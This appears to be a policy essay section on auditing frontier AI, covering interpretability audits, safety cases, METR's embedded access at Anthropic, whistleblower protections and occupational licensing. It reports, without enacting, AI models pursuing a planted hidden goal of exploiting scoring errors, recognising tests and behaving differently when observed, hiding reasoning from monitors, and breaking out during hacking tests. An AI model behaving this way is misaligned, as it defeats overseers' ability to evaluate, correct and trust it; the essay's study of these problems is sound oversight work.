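An auditor would worry less that a model might recognize a test if she could see what the model was computing instead of relying on what it did or wrote. Interpretability researchers try to make this possible by working out what a model's activations represent. Activations are the numbers a model calculates between receiving its input and producing its output.

One experiment shows how useful access to a model's internals and training data might be. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a concealed goal of exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams then tried to discover the goal. The three teams with this access succeeded. The fourth could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and failed.

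The result is a good argument for giving auditors more access than customers have. It is weaker evidence that interpretability works, because the successful teams could also search the training data. The teams also knew there was something to find. A team that finds nothing in an ordinary model can't tell whether the model is clean or the methods are inadequate.

When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it also used interpretability to study how the model's recognition of tests affected its behaviour. Its researchers found internal patterns associated with recognising artificial situations, suppressed them, and repeated the tests. In some cases the model misbehaved more often. The size of such a change gives evaluators a rough indication of how much the original score depended on recognition, though suppressing a pattern may affect the model in other ways.

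The need for such methods is growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An auditor who reads only the transcript therefore sees less of how each new model reached its answer.

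But fully explaining neural networks is no longer the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey says the team now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Full explanations have proved difficult to produce, while translating a model's internal activity into text looks more promising. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be its main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier, from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to more practical problems.

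Interpretability gives an auditor leads. If she finds a reference to concealing an error in a translation of the model's activity, she can check the code for one. But she can't report a translation with nothing suspicious in it as proof of alignment, because nobody knows how often translations leave something out. Differential privacy, by contrast, lets an auditor check one number and state the most that a published statistic can reveal.

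### Shared software, safety cases and assurance levels

Evaluators agree more on tools than on what the results prove. AISI publishes Inspect, free software that packages a test's questions, the tools the model may use and the scoring rules. Another laboratory can run the same package and compare results. This matters for a profession because two practitioners can then disagree about something specific. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has argued that repeatable tests and expertise matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But two evaluators who use Inspect may still choose different tests, just as two auditors of Tern's software might write different patient messages.

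A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with each claim tied to evidence. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have used them for decades. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues sorted the arguments for AI into four types. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that people should defer to credible AI advisers who judge it safe. METR's agreement with Anthropic in October rested mostly on the first argument. Once a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, the developer has to rely on controls or trustworthiness, and METR found much weaker evidence for both.

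Anthropic's eight claims have the general form of a safety case, and reviewers can at least say which ones they doubt, but the wording makes the claims hard to test. No experiment can disprove that a catastrophe is "somewhat likely" to be prevented. If Anthropic instead claimed that its monitors catch at least 80% of sabotage attempts that testers plant in its code, METR could plant 200 attempts and count how many were caught. This test could clearly show that the company was wrong, though it wouldn't settle whether real sabotage would resemble the planted kind.

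Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, thinks this problem is general. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to "verify" or "disprove", and that there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. High scores on alignment tests might only mean that the models learned in training to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore thinks outsiders should spend less effort checking companies' claims and more producing new evidence, as scientists do. Cotra also thinks they should publish as much of it as possible, so that others can judge the evaluators and notice which ones are too friendly.

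The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, is more optimistic about auditing. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. A level 1 audit covers particular systems over a limited period, with limited access, and is close to the best existing practice. At level 4, auditors would verify a company's claims continuously and could detect deliberate deception, which might be enough to support an international treaty. The institute proposed level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2, with deeper access, as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

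The levels would let readers distinguish a two-week document review from a year inside the company, though both can be called an "audit". However, they mostly grade access and rigour. An auditor with full access to the company could still not know how to tell a well-behaved model from one that recognises when it is being tested. Cotra's objection therefore still applies at the highest level, although better access would help researchers find methods that answer it.

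### Six desks at Anthropic

Very small teams do this work. Three people wrote METR's October review, and three investigated the attack on Hugging Face. By comparison, PwC sent thirteen people to Facebook in 2013 to check a privacy programme.

METR depends on donations, including about $17 million it received in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a charitable funding programme. Fortune reported in January 2026 that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to employ 14 people for two years. The British government pays for AISI. Donations keep evaluators from depending on fees from the companies they examine, a dependence that was a weakness of New York's bias audits. But donors could lose interest, and yearly audits of every large developer would need many more people.

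Outside reviewers' access has improved quickly. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR studied the companies' most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, to judge whether AI agents might start operating without permission. In a report to its supporters that June, METR (2026) argued that regular assessments of a whole company were much more promising than reviews of one model at its release. A dangerous model could do damage inside the company before it is released.

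On 15 October, five days before METR published its misalignment review, Anthropic announced that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. Jurkovic and colleagues had started earlier and didn't have this access. Six METR employees now have company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that under the new terms Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, though it can still remove sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise in how tests of frontier models go wrong, and must not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic is also working with the biological risk specialist SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

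Sharing records with outsiders had already proved useful. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three break-ins. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed these without finding another case as serious. Anthropic found the fourth break-in itself, but it might have missed it if it hadn't had to give METR the files. The wider search is reassuring only to the extent that Claude can recognise misconduct by other Claude models.

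The first large review under closer access also showed its limits. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers can't check that disagreement without the evidence, some of which METR thought could be interpreted in several ways.

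The public had the same difficulty with PwC's redacted reports on Facebook. METR's terms are better in one important respect, because METR may say that a company removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Only six weeks earlier, Cotra had hoped for more. Some secrecy is unavoidable if companies are to show outsiders how they train their models, but a regulator could read the full report and say whether the published conclusions follow from it.

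Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to decline the work. He also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave.

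The point about authority seems to me the strongest of these.

Friendships with laboratory staff might make METR's staff gentler than they realise. Even so, METR's staff have repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence in public, and a rule against having friends at a laboratory would exclude many of the people able to do the work. But METR can examine Anthropic only while Anthropic agrees, whereas a data protection officer is at least protected by a law that forbids the company to dismiss her for her advice.

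## What professional status would help and harm in alignment work

METR depends on a laboratory's goodwill, and most people who work on alignment depend on a laboratory for their salary. Professional status could give both groups some independent backing. It would already improve parts of the testing for dangerous capabilities and checks on whether a laboratory followed its own procedures. But it would mostly add the appearance of reliability to judgements about whether a model is aligned, because nobody yet knows how to tell a good judgement from a bad one.

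### A duty to someone other than the employer

A doctor who thinks a hospital's plan will hurt a patient can cite a duty to the patient, but AI developers have no such duty. By 2019, at least 84 groups had published ethical principles for AI, many modelled on medical ethics. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argued that principles work in medicine because of four conditions that AI development lacked. AI assurance, a narrower field, now partly meets some of these conditions.

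| What medicine has | What AI assurance has in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A common aim and a legal duty to the patient | No agreed beneficiary; the company under examination is often the client |
| A long history and shared norms | A short history, and disputes over what an auditor is |
| Proven ways to turn principles into practice | Some for checking procedures and capabilities, few for alignment |
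| Legal and professional accountability | Fines for developers in some states; little discipline for auditors |

A code of ethics could fill the first gap by stating that an evaluator's main duty is to the people a model might harm. But Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. Computing associations can expel members, but expelled members can keep working. Mittelstadt therefore suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, while warning that a focus on individual ethics can distract from how their companies behave. Waldman's privacy engineers fit that warning, because they meant well but still served their employers' interest in data.

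Medicine's norms often followed disasters, as when the Nuremberg Code of 1947 responded to Nazi experiments on prisoners. The break-in at Hugging Face did far less harm, but it is a specific failure that evaluators can use to write rules on isolating tests and responding to alarms. Evaluators also need to hear about less famous failures to learn from them. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to its emergency office, but the public may never see those reports, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

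Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from American pilots and air traffic controllers and published the lessons without naming the people who reported them. AI evaluators could set up a similar system without requiring an exam or a licence.

### Refusing to sign, and speaking out

Suppose a laboratory's managers ask an evaluator to sign a statement that a model can't help anyone make a virus more dangerous, and she thinks two days of testing was too short. A professional rule on minimum evidence would let her refuse without making it a personal dispute. But the managers could still ask a colleague who isn't bound by the rule to sign, unless a law or a customer requires the signer to be bound by it.

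A professional body could expel an evaluator for inventing results or hiding a failed test, but expelling her for missing a goal that the model concealed would be unfair unless the body knew what a competent colleague would have found. Mittelstadt also says that faults in AI systems can rarely be traced to one person.

An evaluator who wants to warn the authorities needs legal protection. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

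SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, has since given laboratory staff some protection. Any employee can report a breach of the law, including a large developer's failure to follow its own safety plan. Staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents can also report a "catastrophic risk" that breaks no law. The statute, as published by FindLaw, lets them go to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with power to act. If one of them shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

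LawAI identifies several gaps in California's whistleblower protections. The state defines catastrophic risk much as Illinois does, so an employee who foresaw an escape like the one in July might not have been able to show that it threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion of damage. The law doesn't protect contractors or outside evaluators, although laboratories often use them for safety testing. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, or 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, though the employee can also sue for damages.

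New York's general whistleblower law protects contractors and covers reports of serious danger to even one person. In September 2026 the state's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger even if no one had broken a law. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues note that this version includes contractors.

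These laws matter more to dissenters than a professional title would. If a professional code required evaluators to report dangers but their state let employers fire them for it, they would have to choose between their job and their membership. A professional body could still help by paying for lawyers and confirming that a member had acted properly.

### What licensing did in other occupations

Licensing could also make evaluation a steadier career. *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* compares 44 countries and finds that licensed workers earn 6% to 19% more than comparable unlicensed workers. Someone has to pay those higher wages, so the case for a licence depends on whether the public gets better work.

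In theory, a licence is most useful when buyers can't judge quality even after they have paid, and an alignment audit is an extreme example. A clinic may eventually notice that its software misses emergencies, but if an auditor finds no hidden goal in a model and the customer sees no sign of one, the customer still can't tell whether the auditor was right or the model concealed the goal. The classic objection, made by the economist Milton Friedman in 1962, is that licences let a profession keep out competitors and charge more without doing better work.

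*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) studied occupations that some states license and others don't. It estimated that licensing destroyed 12% of the total benefit that workers and consumers get from an occupation. Consumers valued licensed services more, which offset 80% of the rise in prices. If a licence raised the price of a service from $100 to $110, for example, the average buyer would value it $8 more and be $2 worse off. Workers bore 70% of the loss.

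Accountancy is closer to AI assurance. Between 1983 and 2015, American states raised the education required of certified public accountants from 120 to 150 credit hours, roughly a fifth year of university. Barrios (2021), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, found that the number of first-time candidates for the licensing exam fell by 15%. The rule deterred candidates strong enough to pass all four parts at once as well as those weak enough to fail all four. Barrios also found that, among more than 23,000 accountants, those who had met the stricter rule were promoted no faster and stayed no longer at their firms.

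Promotion is an indirect measure of quality, and Barrios didn't compare the accuracy of individual accountants' audits. The result also concerns an extra year of study in almost any subject, rather than the licence itself. That year was a greater burden for minority candidates. *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor* (Sutherland et al., 2023) reports that entry fell 13% more among them than among others, and links the difference to family income. At least half the states are now creating routes that require less study, according to Chicago Booth's *Have we been overtraining accountants*.

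The best evidence for licensing comes from midwifery. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared American states and cities that introduced midwifery laws at different times between 1900 and 1940, and found that requiring a licence reduced deaths among mothers by 7% to 8%. IZA World of Labor's *The influence of occupational licensing and regulation*, by contrast, finds little evidence that licensing generally improves quality, health or safety in developed countries.

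The difference probably lies in what the licence could require. By 1900 doctors knew that clean hands and instruments prevented fatal infections, and a licence could spread that practice because an examiner could check whether a midwife knew it. Alignment has no similarly proven method that an examiner could require, so a licence to judge alignment would have the drawbacks that Barrios found without the benefit that Anderson and colleagues found. Losing 15% of candidates would also do more harm in a small field, where three people carried out METR's October review.

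Even a voluntary association may lead to licensing. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) found that an occupation was significantly more likely to become regulated after its members founded a state association. Britain's consortium on AI assurance should therefore decide early which tasks it never wants to reserve for members.

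### Work that changes to suit the audit

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that political demands for accountability had spread auditing from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental policy, and that auditors often couldn't meet those demands. Auditors can't watch all the work, so they check the organisation's own system for controlling it, and the organisation produces the records they need. Sometimes those records stop reflecting the work. Facebook's privacy controls, for example, passed review while Cambridge Analytica held users' data. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* describes a similar focus on documents in the EU's AI Act, under which notified bodies audit the documentation of some systems.

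Power also described a less obvious failure, in which people change their work to suit the audit. This would be more dangerous in alignment. Suppose a model meets the standard if it takes covert actions in fewer than 0.5% of a fixed set of tests. OpenAI's o3 would have passed after its training against covert actions, even though it may partly have learned to recognise tests. Once a certificate depends on the score, every laboratory has a reason to train its models for the tests, which then stop working as a warning.

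Standards can also go out of date without anyone gaming them. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that models adapt to whom they think they are talking to and tend to answer AI laboratory employees more cautiously, though the effects were small on average. Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. If a 2025 standard had required auditors to search the reasoning for such remarks, newer models would now get a cleaner result because they leave the remarks out, even if they still adapt to the person.

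Delaying professional standards also carries risks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how early rules may entrench bad policy while late ones leave the public exposed. It favours laws that make companies disclose evidence, which later rules can use. By the same reasoning, a young profession should standardise what evaluators must report before it standardises how they must test.

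Evaluators who spend months inside a laboratory may also come to see things as its staff do. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors make friends at staff drinks and then find it hard to criticise. But he also said that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Keeping evaluators out of the laboratory would protect their independence but make them less effective. Rotating them is a better remedy, and American law already requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to change every five years.

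Software can also make auditors dependent on the organisations they audit. In *Auditability in the digital age*, Power warns that auditing could become one more app attached to the audited organisation's systems, so that its evidence is no longer independent. METR had this problem when it used an OpenAI model to read the transcripts of OpenAI's agents. A professional rule could at least require auditors to repeat part of the analysis with another developer's model.

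### Researchers without credentials

People with no credential in the field did some of the best checking of privacy and hiring audits. Students at Cornell searched for New York's missing bias audits, an economist tested TRUSTe's seals, and a lawyer critiqued the Facebook assessments. A rule that only licensed auditors could publish findings about AI systems would stop people like them from publishing.

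Independent researchers can already lose their accounts or be threatened with lawsuits for testing AI systems. For example, a researcher who tests whether a public chatbot will explain how to grow a pathogen has to send it requests the company forbids. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research that follows rules on disclosing flaws. To tell researchers from criminals, a company could let universities or non-profits vouch for researchers, and offer an independent appeal to anyone it suspended.

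These promises would bind only the companies that made them. American law gives researchers partial protection. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and research on bias or deception may not count as security research. In 2024 federal officials refused to exempt research on AI's trustworthiness from the copyright law against bypassing digital locks.

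Vouching could bring back the exclusion that the proposal is meant to prevent, since a self-taught researcher may know nobody at a university. A fairer law would protect any researcher who acts responsibly, which might mean not harming users, leaving other people's data alone and giving the company time to fix a dangerous flaw before publishing it. But a laboratory can reasonably ask for security checks and a known employer before giving someone access to unreleased models, because a leak could do serious damage.

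### Three jobs that need different rules

The arguments for and against a profession apply unequally to the tasks that people call AI auditing.

| Job | Can others check the answer? | What a profession would add now |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that a laboratory followed its own procedures | Usually, from records and interviews | Real reliability |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Yes if the test finds one; only partly if it doesn't | Some reliability, mainly in reporting and safe testing |
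| Judging whether a model is aligned | Not yet | Mostly the look of it |

Professional status would help auditors check whether a laboratory followed its own procedures. Two competent auditors with the same logs should agree on whether the laboratory ran its filters as promised. Auditors already know how to sample records, trace gaps and resist a client's excuses. Training and discipline would improve this work, and an exam could test it fairly. The danger is that readers could mistake a good audit for evidence that the model is safe, when the laboratory may have faithfully followed a weak plan. A professional rule could require the first page of the audit report to state that the auditor didn't assess the model's safety.

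**Testing capabilities.** A successful break-in proves that a model can hack, but a failed attempt may only mean that the evaluators used poor prompts or gave up too soon. A profession could require evaluators to report how long they tried, what tools the model had and whether the developer's safeguards were on. It could also set rules for isolating the tests, which doesn't require better science.

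Alignment work could have a practical exam too. Examiners could train a model to hide its hacking ability unless the prompt contains a password, then see which candidates can elicit the ability without the password. The examiners would know the right answer, which they wouldn't for an ordinary model. Passing wouldn't prove that a candidate could find an ability nobody had planted, so the exam would be better as optional evidence of skill than as a requirement for working in the field.

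Two certified evaluators could follow the same method, agree that a model is aligned, and both be wrong because the model recognised their tests and behaved differently. Their agreement would show only that they had the same training. Shared credentials might make such errors harder to catch if evaluators stopped trying unusual methods that could expose them.

When accountants can't get enough evidence to say whether a company's accounts are right, they issue a "disclaimer of opinion". This custom would help in alignment work, where an evaluator could issue a disclaimer and still publish any misbehaviour she found. If a professional code made the disclaimer the normal result, a laboratory couldn't present the absence of bad findings as a professional's approval.

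### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Several designs would give evaluators some benefits of a profession without a licence.

| Design | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct without a licence | Grounds to refuse, with nobody excluded | Little effect unless someone enforces it |
| Registration of firms but not researchers | A way to remove bad firms; outsiders stay free to publish | Customers may take registration for approval |
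| Auditor chosen by a public body and paid by the developer | Less reason to please the developer | The public body must recognise competence |
| Evaluators paid from a common fund | No dependence on one client | Someone must control the fund |

A professional code could take effect immediately if buyers enforced it, for instance by hiring only signatories and publishing the reason when they drop one. Registering firms suits procedural checks, which companies sell as a fairly standard service. California's AB 1405 comes close to this, though it requires anyone who conducts a covered audit to register.

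Changing who chooses and pays auditors has the strongest evidence. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this arrangement for a random group of factories. Their auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that others would recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

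The auditors in Gujarat already knew how to measure smoke, and the new arrangement gave them a reason to report it honestly. A similar arrangement should work about as well for checking a laboratory's procedures, because a second team can inspect the same logs. It would help less with alignment, where a second reading can't show whether the first was right, but it would still remove one reason for evaluators to overstate their confidence.

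Public control also has risks, because a government can forbid a sound method against the advice of leading researchers, as the Commerce Department did in 2026 when it banned adding noise to statistics. To limit this risk, a public body could choose the auditor but let the auditor choose the tests, and could edit the report only to keep dangerous information secret. Illinois could try part of this before its first mandatory audits in 2028. Each developer would propose three qualified firms, the state would pick one, and a second firm would recheck a sample of the first firm's work.
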